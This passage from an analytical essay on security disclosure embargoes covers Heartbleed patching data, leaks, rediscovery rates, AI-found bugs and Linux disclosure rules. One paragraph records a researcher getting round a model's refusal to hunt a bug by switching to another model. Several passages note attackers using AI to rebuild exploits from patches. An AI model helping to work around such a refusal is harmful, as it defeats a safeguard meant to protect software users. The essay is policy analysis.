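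Weaver's argument is stronger than a rival hosting company might think. Two days after publication, two Amazon networks held nearly 9% of the vulnerable web servers that Durumeric and colleagues found. Amazon did not manage those machines directly. It could have used early notice to fix its own services, but its customers would have had to patch their own servers, and Amazon could not have asked them to without revealing the vulnerability.

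The order of notification is harder to defend. Google told at least one content network before it told OpenSSL, whose patch everybody else needed. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, called this "very selfish" in the Illawarra Mercury. Patrick Gray, a security journalist, thought it reasonable for Google to fix its own servers first, and doubted that 11 more days mattered for a bug that was two years old. Codenomicon's discovery weakens his argument, because it shows another team was days away from finding the flaw. Perez also asked why OpenSSL waited five days to tell the Linux companies, and the case for protecting Cloudflare does not explain that delay.

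The few hours' notice that some of them got seems to have made little difference. Perez apologised that nobody at Debian had been available to respond on Monday morning. He later told the list that Debian sent out its fix at about 21:37 UTC, and an Ubuntu developer wrote that Ubuntu, which had had no warning, sent out its own at about 21:48. Both fixes came roughly four hours after OpenSSL's.

OpenSSL handled its next serious flaw better. On 2 June 2014, three days before publication, it offered the patches to operating-system makers. Within hours, Red Hat and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, had each found a fault in them, and OpenSSL sent corrected versions the same day. Solar Designer, who circulated the timeline, thought the amount of notice was "just right". The Register (2014) reported that in September OpenSSL adopted a policy of giving operating-system makers a few days' warning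 of serious flaws, and told recipients not to use their early access in marketing.

### How quickly did servers get the patch?

To measure patching, Durumeric and colleagues adapted ZMap, a program that can test very large numbers of internet addresses. They sent each server a Heartbeat message with no content and a stated length of zero. A patched server ignores such a message, while a vulnerable one sends back a little random filler, so the researchers could identify vulnerable servers without reading anyone's data.

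From 9 April, two days after Heartbleed became public, they repeatedly scanned the million most popular websites, as ranked by the company Alexa, and random samples of 1% of all public internet addresses. Their scanner had a bug that marked a server as safe if the test timed out. They estimated that it missed between 6.5 and 10.5% of vulnerable servers, so the true totals were somewhat higher than they reported.

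Because the scans began late, the researchers had to estimate how many sites were vulnerable at the start. Their upper limit was 55%, because 60% of the popular sites offering HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, still supported Heartbeat on 9 April, and about 91% of those ran server software known to be affected. Their lower limit was 24%, based on a survey made before the announcement. About a third of the sites in that survey supported newer encryption features that had arrived in OpenSSL along with Heartbeat, and 73% of those ran affected software. Many news reports used a figure of two-thirds, which came from Codenomicon. That figure was the combined market share of Apache and Nginx, and it did not exclude servers with older, safe versions of OpenSSL.

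On 9 April, about 11% of the popular HTTPS sites were still vulnerable, and by 4 June the share had fallen to 3.1%. If the starting range is right, between half and four-fifths of the affected sites had patched within two days, and between 87% and 94% within two months. Across all public addresses, 6% of HTTPS servers, or about two million machines, were vulnerable on 9 April, and 1.9% were on 4 June.

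The largest sites patched much faster. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, but only five still were when the researcher Mustafa Al-Bassam tested them 22 hours after publication. Most are not known to have been warned in advance. Public news was enough to get nearly all companies with capable staff to patch within a day, which suggests that a longer embargo would have spared them hours of exposure rather than weeks.

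Those hours could still have mattered. Schneier wrote in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that hackers began exploiting the flaw within minutes, but he gave no evidence. The first attempt in Durumeric and colleagues' network records came 21 and a half hours after publication, but they were watching only a few networks and thought attackers had probably tried popular sites sooner.

They also searched older recordings of traffic and found no attempts before 7 April. This is good evidence that nobody was scanning widely for vulnerable servers during the embargo. The evidence is weaker for earlier years, because only Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had recordings from before November 2013, and those covered just February and March of 2012 and 2013. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had pointed to a possible attack in November 2013. The researchers' only records from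 then came from a decoy server that went online that month.

### The servers that stayed vulnerable

Patching of popular sites almost stopped after two weeks. On 9 April, ten networks held 57% of the vulnerable HTTPS servers but only 8.6% of all HTTPS servers. Between 22 and 23 April, the share of servers across the internet that were vulnerable fell from 4.6% to 2.6%, mainly because a handful of hosting companies patched their machines. One of them, Minotavar Computers, had held 18.5% of the vulnerable servers two weeks earlier.

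Other owners had no update to install. OpenSSL was also inside printers, firewalls, security cameras, storage drives and a till system for pizza shops, and each manufacturer had to produce its own update. Of the 588,686 vulnerable machines that the team found on 24 April, 17 days after publication, 56% were devices of this kind. The researchers thought that owners probably had no way to patch many of these devices. The two days of preparation in the original plan could hardly have solved this, even if every manufacturer had been told.

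The researchers tried emailing the people responsible for the rest. They left out the devices, as well as IP addresses registered to Amazon and to RIPE, the European address registry, because neither organization managed the machines. This left about 150,000 servers. Network owners publish an email address for complaints, and the team used it to send each owner a list of its vulnerable machines, an explanation and a link to repair instructions. To measure the effect, they randomly split the contacts into two groups and wrote to one on 28 April and the other on 7 May.

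After one day, 20.6% of the contacts in the first group had begun patching, compared with 10.8% in the second group, which had not yet been emailed. After eight days, the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The first group's rate was 12.7 percentage points, or 47%, higher, and because the contacts were divided at random, the emails very likely caused the difference. The second group caught up after it was emailed, and both groups levelled off at about 57%.

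These percentages overstate the number of repaired machines, because the researchers counted a contact as patched once it had fixed one server on its list. Still, the emails cost little and worked. More than 77% of recipients never replied, but 59% of those had done some patching within three weeks.

The experiment also suggests why publicity had stopped working. All seventeen operators who answered a short survey already knew about Heartbleed and had tried to deal with it. They usually said that their own scans had missed the remaining vulnerable servers or that somebody else controlled them. A list of specific machines gave these operators information that another general warning could not. The sample was small and came from people who had replied helpfully, so it probably does not represent the most neglectful owners. Durumeric and colleagues also wondered whether the emails worked so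 well only because Heartbleed was famous.

### A patched server could still be compromised

The patch stopped a server from leaking memory, but it did not help if someone had already copied the server's private key. Such a theft left no trace in OpenSSL's logs, so owners generally could not know whether it had happened. The safe course was to create a new key, get a new certificate for it, and have the issuer revoke the old certificate, which would tell browsers to stop trusting it. Users then needed new passwords, since thieves might have those too.

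Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, measured how many site owners reissued and revoked their certificates. They used roughly weekly internet scans from October 2013 to April 2014, which recorded each server's certificate. To identify servers that had been vulnerable before being patched, they looked for servers that supported Heartbeat, since OpenSSL was the only common server software that turned it on by default, and excluded those that showed signs of different software. They checked this method against 8,651 servers that other researchers had found vulnerable on 9 April, and it correctly identified 98.1% of them.

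At the end of April, about 10% of the certificates linked to the flaw were on servers that still had it. Of the 107,712 certificates that needed replacing, owners had replaced only 26.7% and left more than 87% unrevoked. The repair was nearly complete by the usual measure of patch coverage, but most of the potentially stolen keys would still have worked.

Durumeric and colleagues found an even lower replacement rate of 10% within a month. The two results are compatible because their figure covers only popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after Heartbleed became public, which excludes the owners who acted fastest. Of the sites that did replace their certificates, 14% kept the same private key and so gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues found the same mistake in 4.1% of the replacements they attributed to Heartbleed.

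Uncertainty seems to have been one reason for the poor response. In 2008, owners affected by a fault in Debian's version of OpenSSL knew for certain that their keys were bad, because the fault had made them guessable. Durumeric and colleagues found that owners patched Heartbleed faster than the Debian fault but replaced certificates more slowly, perhaps because the theft of a key was only a possibility. Zhang and colleagues asked a few administrators about their response and got seven replies. Some had not replaced their certificates because they had patched soon after the announcement, overlooking the fact that the flaw had already existed for two years.

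Revocation was also expensive. Cloudflare, which had patched a week before the public knew, hesitated to revoke its customers' certificates and did not do so on a large scale until mid-April. It then revoked more than 100,000 in one day, according to the programme note for *Heartache and Heartbleed*, a Chaos Computer Club conference talk. Browsers check for revoked certificates by downloading lists, and one issuer's list grew from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. Cloudflare estimated that the extra traffic would cost about $400,000 a month. Many browsers did not check most certificates for revocation.

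Replacing a site's key also did not protect its past traffic. Someone who had recorded the encrypted traffic and later stole the old key could often decrypt the recordings, unless the site used forward secrecy, a method that gives each connection its own temporary key. In May 2014, only 44% of the connections that Durumeric and colleagues observed used it. Some sites also replaced their certificates without revoking the old ones, and Zhang and colleagues calculated that a thief could keep using some of those sites' old keys until 2020.

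## Why do embargoed secrets get out early?

OpenSSL announced Heartbleed earlier than planned because someone else had also found the flaw, and outsiders worked out Meltdown largely from public patches. In other cases, someone who had agreed to keep the secret talked, or a thief gained access to the files. Each cause needs a different remedy. Telling fewer people makes a careless remark less likely, but it doesn't stop an outsider from finding the same flaw.

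### When someone inside talks

The best-known slip by an insider involved the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numeric addresses. Early in 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a practical way to feed false answers to the servers that do this, so that someone who typed in their bank's name could be sent to a thief's machine. Sixteen engineers met at Microsoft on 31 March to plan the repair. Nothing leaked before 8 July, more than three months later, when Microsoft, Cisco and the makers of BIND, the most widely used DNS server, all released patches.

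Kaminsky then asked for a second period of silence. He planned to explain the flaw at the Black Hat conference on 6 August, and he wanted other researchers not to speculate about it until then, to give network operators time to install the patches. Some researchers thought he was exaggerating an old problem, so he explained the flaw privately to a few of them, including Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano, who then vouched for him in public.

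On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a German researcher known as Halvar Flake, published a guess. He didn't believe that silence among well-meaning researchers gave anyone more time. His guess was close, and the same day Matasano published on its blog a full explanation it had prepared for later. Matasano withdrew the post within minutes and apologised, but copies were already circulating, and exploits were public two days later. The planned 29 days of silence had lasted 13. Dullien had no inside information, so the details would probably have come out before August anyway, but Matasano's post confirmed that his guess was close.

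In October 2026, a rumour about PHP set off a similar chain of events, though it contained no technical details. PHP is a programming language used by more than 70% of websites, according to an estimate quoted in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). Its developers had patches for two critical vulnerabilities that could let a stranger run commands on a web server, and planned to release them on Thursday 22 October. That Tuesday, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News posted that an announcement was coming, citing a "reliable source". A security firm, watchTowr, publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, according to Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026). The user later claimed not to have known about any restrictions, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke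 the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted the PHP Foundation's account of what followed. The rumour gave the wrong release time and overstated the severity. PHP then announced that patches were coming and moved the release forward by a day. About half an hour after the announcement, Calif, one of the firms that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. Calif deleted it, but copies spread and helped others develop exploits before the patches were out.

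Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, also shipped the fixes before the agreed time. The PHP Foundation accused it of breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of exploits had justified shipping early. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) found those reports unconvincing and thought Lorenc had made the wrong decision.

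None of these people seems to have meant any harm, but someone else may already have known about the flaws. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That was about three days before the forum post, so the post cannot have caused it. The attempt could have come from an earlier leak, a separate discovery or a researcher's test, and we can't tell which from the date alone. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies also saw attempts before the release, but the rumour and the video may have prompted some of them.

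### Leakers and thieves

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft gives selected security companies details of vulnerabilities shortly before it releases patches, so that their products can recognise attacks from the first day. In March 2012, days after Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature, an exploit appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had found the flaw, recognised data in it that he had written and submitted in confidence. Microsoft concluded that a MAPP member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its confidentiality agreement, and expelled the company.

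The suspected MAPP leak of 2025 is more famous, but the evidence for it is much weaker. It concerned SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. In May 2025, the Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa broke into a SharePoint server at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, and Microsoft received the details privately. Microsoft released patches on 8 July, but it says attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaws the day before. The patches were incomplete, and attackers found ways around them and broke into hundreds of servers. Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups based in China.

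Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative said that MAPP members had received details on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. He thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used those details to build an exploit. Bloomberg reported later that month that Microsoft was investigating this possibility. In August Microsoft stopped sending sample exploit code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Microsoft did not identify a leaker and declined to discuss the state of its inquiry.

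The attacks began before the patch, and MAPP members already had the details, but nobody has publicly shown that this early access led to the attacks. Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable told The Register that the attackers might have worked out the exploit themselves, perhaps with an AI model, since another researcher had used Google's Gemini to help reproduce it. Anyone who followed the contest had also known since May that SharePoint contained a serious flaw. Microsoft's restriction was a reasonable precaution in either case, because members cannot pass on exploit code they don't have.

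Embargoed secrets can also be stolen. In September 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had been reading its private bug records for about a year. The intruder had taken over the account of a trusted user who had reused a password from another site. The records included 53 severe vulnerabilities, ten of which were still unpatched when the intruder saw them. Mozilla believed that the intruder had used one of the vulnerabilities to attack Firefox users that August. Every vendor with a private bug tracker runs this risk, and one stolen password can expose many embargoed bugs at once.

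### When the repair gives the flaw away

Unlike most patches, the one from Kaminsky's group was designed to reveal little about the flaw it fixed. It made DNS servers send their queries from unpredictable port numbers, which made it harder to forge an answer that matched a query. Experts had recommended this as a general defence for years, so someone who read the patch learned little about the particular attack. The Linux patches for Meltdown also looked like a general defence, until the urgency of the developers' work revealed that they were fixing a specific flaw.

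A small case from August 2026 shows how little time this can now leave. Cohttp is a library of reusable code that handles web requests for programs written in the OCaml language. Sapphire Livingstone found that a specially written web address could make some servers return files from outside the folder they were meant to publish. According to OSV's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, the OCaml security team received the report on 11 August. A proposed fix was posted for public review on 14 August, and the fixed version followed on 20 August.

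Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who worked on the fix, wrote that "within about ten minutes (!)" of the proposal going up, his website was receiving probes for the kind of address the fix was meant to block (quoted in Willison, 28 August 2026). He concluded that automated programs were watching public code for security changes. He would normally have thought a release within a week or two reasonable. Cohttp's release took six days, during which the fix was public but there was no new version to install.

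Madhavapeddy also showed that a hint about a bug could be enough for his AI agents to find it. Claude Fable, a closed model, refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The refusal was only a small obstacle because he had access to another capable model.

The probes are weaker evidence than they may sound. A probe isn't a successful break-in, and scanners have tried this sort of address on web servers for decades, so some of the requests may have arrived by chance. The release announcement, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, doesn't mention them. But Madhavapeddy knows his site's normal traffic, and he found the timing remarkable. His explanation is plausible, since it costs little to have a program read every change to a public project and ask a model whether each one fixes a vulnerability.

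One remedy is to review security fixes in private and publish them with the finished release. In a project with a few volunteers, this means fewer reviewers and a greater risk of a bad patch. It also doesn't prevent people from finding the flaw without seeing the patch.

### How often did strangers find the same flaw?

Two groups discovered Heartbleed independently. How often such collisions happen became a policy question in the 2010s, because intelligence agencies were keeping some vulnerabilities secret for their own use. If other people soon find the same flaws, keeping them secret leaves the public exposed for little gain.

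Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often different parties independently find the same vulnerability, and got very different answers. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, searched records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the Firefox and Chromium browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL for flaws that more than one party had reported. They estimated that 15 to 20% of vulnerabilities are independently rediscovered within a year. For Android, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days and about 20% within 90.

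In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimate that someone else finds and publishes about 5.7% of secret flaws each year. They studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had gathered between 2002 and 2016, and checked how many of the underlying flaws others had since made public. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after its first discovery.

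The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Herr and colleagues used the bug trackers of popular products, where duplicates are common because many researchers compete for rewards and often run similar tools on the same code. The exploits in Ablon and Bogart's RAND study came from people who wanted their flaws to last and may have chosen obscure ones. Ablon and Bogart could also count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they would have missed a flaw that another government found and kept secret. Their 5.7% is probably too low as an estimate of all rediscovery.

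The higher figure is probably the better guide for embargoes, because an embargoed flaw usually sits in a well-known product that many people are examining, and nobody has selected it for being hard to find. Still, even at a rediscovery rate of 20% a year, most flaws would stay undiscovered by others through a 90-day embargo, so vendors could reasonably worry more about leaks from their own partners than about strangers finding the same flaw.

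### What AI changed in 2026

By spring 2026, maintainers of open-source software were reporting something quite different. On 28 April the developer Jeremy Stanley told the oss-security mailing list that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw that a large language model (LLM) had found, and to stop working on such flaws under embargo. Another developer, Clemens Lang, answered that independent groups using LLMs were already reporting the same issues during the embargo period. Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, added that the Linux kernel was getting duplicates from different groups in the time it took to merge a fix, "just within a few days". (Greg KH is Greg Kroah-Hartman, who had criticised Intel over Spectre.)

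Reports to the Linux kernel's private security list had also increased at least tenfold in two years, from two or three a week to five to ten a day by March 2026, according to figures from the kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Most of the reports were sound. Smaller projects also received more reports. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said in a comment quoted by Willison that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. He estimated that about three-quarters of them contained something worth looking at.

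Tarreau's 3 May draft of new rules for reporting Linux kernel bugs (Tarreau 2026, in *Documentation*) asked people who used AI to write short reports and test their claims, but did not yet tell them to give up secrecy. The rules were stricter two weeks later. The kernel's *Security bugs* document now says that anyone who found a bug with AI assistance "must treat it as public", because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Reporters may describe the bug in public but should keep the code that triggers it private, and maintainers can ask them for it.

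Linus Torvalds defended the change on 17 May in a message that GamingOnLinux (2026) quotes. He called the private list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were "finding the same things with the same tools". Maintainers spent their time forwarding reports or replying that they had fixed the bug weeks earlier. A private list makes this worse because reporters can't see what others have sent. Torvalds also argued that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", so there was little point in treating them as secrets.

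His complaint about wasted work is easy to accept, and it would justify a public list even if no attacker had ever found one of these bugs. The evidence doesn't fully support the claim about secrecy. The duplicate reports show that honest researchers with similar tools find the same bugs, and attackers with those tools presumably do too. But the kernel is among the most closely examined programs in the world, and nobody has published the share of its AI-found bugs that only one person reported. A flaw in hospital scanner software, which few outsiders can obtain, may stay secret much longer.

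But other maintainers seem to share the kernel developers' view. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer posting in the same thread, listed the makers of three DNS servers among them. One of the three was BIND, whose developers helped keep Kaminsky's flaw secret for months in 2008.

Anthropic uses its models to find vulnerabilities in other people's software. In November, its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reported "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improved, and gave this as a reason for shortening its deadlines. Anthropic explained that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company is well placed to notice this because it reports so many flaws, but it published no figure, so its rate can't be compared with rediscovery rates from 2017.

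Two security firms seem to have found at least one of the same PHP flaws within weeks of each other, if the accounts of both discoveries are right. Krazit, following the PHP Foundation, credits the discovery of the flaws in August to Calif, working through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted models, and names Wiz among those who verified them later. But in the timeline that Willison quotes, Wiz says it discovered the first flaw itself on 19 August, using its own tool with models from Google and OpenAI, and reported its findings on 24 August.

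One of the flaws had been known since a security audit in 2024, as Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Nobody knew then how to turn it into an attack that ran commands on a server, and PHP's small team could not agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software. The flaw seemed tolerable for two years, until researchers working with AI found out how dangerous it was. Even so, the public did not learn of the PHP flaws until 20 October, 57 days after Wiz's report. AI has made rediscovery much more common, but some embargoes can still hold.

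### An illustrative model

A simple model helps to show how these causes combine. Suppose *n* insiders know a secret and each leaks it at a constant rate *a* per month, while outsiders rediscover the flaw at a rate *r*. Any one of these events ends the secret, so the rates add up to *n·a + r*. If the events are independent, the chance that the secret survives *t* months is

exp(−(*n·a* + *r*)·*t*).

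If 50 insiders each leak at a rate of 0.002 a month, or roughly one chance in 500, their combined rate is 0.1. A rediscovery rate *r* of 0.015 a month gives a 16% chance of rediscovery in a year, near the low end of Herr and colleagues' range. The two rates total 0.115 a month, so the chance of keeping the secret for seven months, as long as the Spectre embargo lasted, is exp(−0.805), or 45%. If AI raises *r* to 0.3, the total becomes 0.4 and the chance falls to 6%. At that higher rate, a one-month embargo would still have a 67% chance of holding.

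These rates are invented, though 0.015 is loosely tied to the 2017 data. The table also includes a smaller group of five insiders for comparison.

| Insiders | Rediscovery rate per month | Still secret after one month | Still secret after seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.015 | 89% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.015 | 98% | 84% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 67% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 73% | 11% |

At the old rediscovery rate, telling 5 people instead of 50 nearly doubles the chance of keeping a secret for seven months. At the new rate, the secret will probably get out in that time either way, and even over a single month the smaller group improves the chance of keeping it by only six percentage points. If rediscovery really is this fast, the usual reason for telling few people is much weaker. The disagreement between the two 2017 studies matters much less. Using Ablon and Bogart's 5.7% a year instead of 16% raises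 the chance that a secret shared with 50 insiders lasts seven months only from 45% to 48%, because the insiders are the main risk.

For some software, a rediscovery rate of 0.3 per month may be far too low. It implies an average wait of more than three months, but the kernel's maintainers see duplicates within days. With an average wait of ten days (*r* = 3) and 50 insiders, a secret would have about an even chance of surviving a week.

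The leak rate is just as uncertain. Thousands of people worked on Spectre and Meltdown. If even a thousand of them had each leaked at a rate of 0.002 a month, the chance of the secret lasting seven months would have been less than one in a million. It makes more sense to count organisations than people, or to assume that engineers who know only their own part of a problem are much less likely to leak it.

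The model assumes independence, which doesn't fully hold in the cases above. Insiders influence one another. In the PHP case, Calif's mistaken video followed a rumour within hours. Embargoes can also fail together, since the thief in Mozilla's records could read dozens of secrets through one account. Insiders affect outsiders too. The Graz team found Meltdown partly because engineers who knew about it were pushing so hard for KAISER. Adding people to an embargo can therefore raise *r* as well as *n*, and the model leaves this out.

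Rediscoveries aren't independent either. Researchers who use the same model tend to find the same flaws, and the release of a better model can raise *r* for thousands of programs on the same day. Vendors who assume a constant rate based on the months before the release would then underestimate the risk of rediscovery.

Using a single value of *r* also treats all flaws as equally easy to find, which makes secrets that last a long time look rarer than they are. Suppose AI tools find half of all flaws at a rate of 0.6 a month and never find the other half. The average is still 0.3, but with 50 insiders the share of secrets that survive seven months rises from 6% to 25%. Nearly all the survivors are flaws that the tools cannot find, but a vendor rarely knows whether a newly reported flaw is of that kind.

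Finally, in the model, a secret counts as lost no matter who finds it. Codenomicon reported Heartbleed to the Finnish authorities after finding it, and most of the duplicate reports on the kernel's list came from people trying to help. These reports show that attackers could have found the same flaws, but they don't show how many attackers did.

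## Who is told early, and what happens to those who are not?

Every organisation that joins an embargo can have a patch ready for its users on publication day, but it is also one more place where a leak can start. A rough calculation shows why this trade-off favours large organisations even if nobody means to favour them. Suppose an organisation serves a share *s* of all affected users, and early notice gets the patch to them *d* days sooner. It leaks with probability *p*, and a leak exposes everyone for *L* days. Telling it reduces total exposure only if

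*s·d* > *p·L*.

If early notice saves an organisation's users two days, a leak sets all affected users back five days, and the chance of a leak is 1%, the organisation qualifies for notice only if it serves more than 2.5% of affected users. A hosting company that serves 10% qualifies, but one that serves 0.5% does not. Two hundred companies of the smaller size could serve the entire market without any of them qualifying, although their customers face the same danger as a larger company's customers.

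These numbers are invented, but the inequality also suggests a remedy. If the risk of a leak grows with time, telling the small hosts only three days before a thirty-day embargo ends cuts *p* to 0.1%. The threshold then falls to 0.25%, so they qualify for early notice. Manion told the Senate about a similar scheme, in which the makers of the flawed component hear first, followed by the vendors who build on it. In rare cases, big service providers, operators of critical infrastructure and national response teams hear as well. He also thought cases with more participants need shorter embargoes.

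CERT/CC routinely tells more organisations about a flaw than the chip makers told about Spectre. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified. That is well under one leak per thousand cases, so a 1% chance of a leak per organisation is probably far too high an estimate for an ordinary flaw. But he could count only the leaks that came to light, and few of CERT/CC's cases were as tempting to leak as Spectre.

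### Rules for getting in

Most embargoes have no published admission rules. An exception is linux-distros, a private mailing list for the companies and projects that produce Linux distributions, which are complete operating systems built on Linux. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* gives nine conditions for joining. A distribution must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw's publication. One that only rebuilds another distribution must show that early notice would speed up its fixes. A list member or a long-standing participant in the list's public counterpart must vouch for the applicant, and each application is discussed publicly.

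The ten-day condition makes sense because a week's notice does little for users whose vendor takes months to act. Requiring applicants to have someone vouch for them is harder on newcomers, who may be competent but know nobody. The rules also exclude banks, hospitals and cloud companies that run Linux only for their own use, however many people depend on them.

Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw, and may not hint at the flaw to their customers or the rest of their company. A member who leaks information must report the leak at once and investigate it. No embargo may last longer than 14 days, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven.

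Fourteen days is too short to redesign how an operating system uses a processor. Linux kernel developers therefore adopted a separate procedure for hardware flaws in 2019, after their experience with Spectre. A chip maker contacts a small team of kernel developers, who set up an encrypted mailing list for that flaw and bring in the specialists they need. The company should also name the other organisations that know, so that engineers can talk to one another. Intel had prevented this in 2017. The developers give their word instead of signing non-disclosure agreements, and anyone who breaks it loses access to information about that flaw and future ones. The embargo has no fixed maximum length, but the parties should agree on the shortest time the work requires and not extend it to suit a conference.

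The international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) published guidelines for disclosure among many parties in June 2017, the same month that Horn reported Spectre. The guidelines advise vendors to build contacts before an emergency, communicate clearly, plan for an early leak and use a coordinator when a case becomes too large. They set no time limit and no criteria for who should be included, so whoever runs the case still chooses the recipients. Manion, who co-chaired two of FIRST's groups on disclosure, doubted that the choice could ever be entirely fair. A coordinator nearly always misses some vendor further down the supply chain or makes vendors who are ready wait for those who are not.

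In May 2026, the kernel developers adopted a rule that treats bugs found with AI as public from the start, so nobody gets early notice of them. This is fair to small distributions in that Red Hat hears no sooner than they do, but a small team may need more time to respond.

### Which distributions knew about Copy Fail?

Linux distributions apparently got no early warning of Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account take complete control of a machine. According to UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026), it affected most distributions released since 2017. The kernel's security team received the report on 23 March 2026, and the fix entered the public code on 1 April. The announcement came on 29 April, and a working exploit was public within a day.

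Will Dormann, a former CERT/CC analyst, wrote that Theori, the security company that found the flaw, seemed to have contacted only the kernel developers. Four days after the announcement, James (2026) was still asking in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* exactly what Theori had told them. James works on Gentoo, a distribution that takes part in the linux-distros mailing list, so a private warning to that list would probably have reached him. No distribution seems to have contradicted Dormann, though Theori could have told one without anyone else knowing.

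The distributions could have found the fix in the public code at any time during those 28 days, but little showed that it was important. It was described as mostly reversing an earlier change and removing complexity. Dormann pointed out that the kernel team now gives nearly every bug a CVE, the public identifying number for a vulnerability, so the one for Copy Fail did not stand out.

Replying to James's thread, Kroah-Hartman (2026) could not remember whether the report had included an exploit, because hundreds or thousands of others had arrived since. He explained that the security team gets bugs fixed and makes no announcements "of anything to anyone". Reporters can warn the distributions themselves, but under the kernel's instructions they should not contact linux-distros until they have studied what doing so will require of them. When another developer, Emily Shepherd, complained that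 this would put people off, Kroah-Hartman answered, "Great, that's the intention!" He thought the list caused more trouble than it was worth.

He also suggested that only distributions that don't follow the kernel's regular stable releases had a grievance. This is a fair point about how to receive fixes, but many distributions keep an older kernel for years and select the changes they need. One sentence identifying this change as urgent would have helped them. Theori could have written it, but the kernel team's instructions discouraged that.

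A warning would not have been safe for long, however. Days later the distributions did get private notice of a related flaw, with an embargo until 12 May. Its fix was already in the public code, and by 7 May an outsider who didn't know about the embargo had built an exploit from it. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a reply to the outsider signed "sam" took this as a sign of how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. To help with Copy Fail, notice would therefore probably have had to come a few days before 1 April, while the fix was still private.

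### May insiders patch their own systems first?

Practitioners disagree about whether someone who learns of a flaw early should be allowed to protect live systems before everyone else can. Google and Cloudflare did so with Heartbleed, and the large cloud companies did so with Meltdown. Early patching leaves fewer targets if the secret gets out, and a cloud company or content network can protect millions of people at once. But insiders who are already safe have less reason to hurry on behalf of everyone else, and their changes may reveal the flaw. The linux-distros rules allow early patching only in "rare extreme cases", for infrastructure essential to users' security, and the change must reveal as little as possible.

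The best-known dispute concerned KRACK, a weakness in the standard that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. An attacker within radio range could make a device reuse an encryption key and then read some of what it sent. On 15 July 2017, Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, told OpenBSD, a free, security-focused operating system, about the flaw. Theo de Raadt, who leads the project, objected that writing a fix and then withholding it for a month discourages volunteers. Vanhoef agreed to let OpenBSD patch quietly, which it did on 30 August. By then CERT/CC had begun notifying many more vendors, and publication slipped to 16 October. As a result, OpenBSD's fix was public for 47 days before other vendors were due to release theirs.

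OpenBSD had broken no promise, but Vanhoef wrote on his KRACK website that he regretted the compromise, because others might have discovered the flaw by studying the patch. In future, he would tell OpenBSD about flaws closer to the end of an embargo. Manion told the Senate that coordinators sometimes withhold notice from a vendor whose policy doesn't fit the embargo. He cited KRACK as an example and thought the same concern might have influenced who heard about Spectre. Some penalty of this kind is hard to avoid, since vendors who wait would otherwise be worse off than those who don't. But the penalty falls on OpenBSD's users, who get their next patch later.

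Nine years later, the PHP embargo led to a similar quarrel over a much shorter gap. Chainguard published its fixed packages at 07:41 UTC on 21 October 2026, about six hours before the coordinated release. In the statement Greig quotes, the PHP Foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix "while every other PHP user was still waiting".

Chainguard's Dan Lorenc answered that disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of attacks. He wrote that other security vendors in the group had confirmed exploits in the wild, and that Chainguard had made its packages available to everyone, not just its customers. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that those vendors had reported only probing and attempted exploits. Barnes argued that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing.

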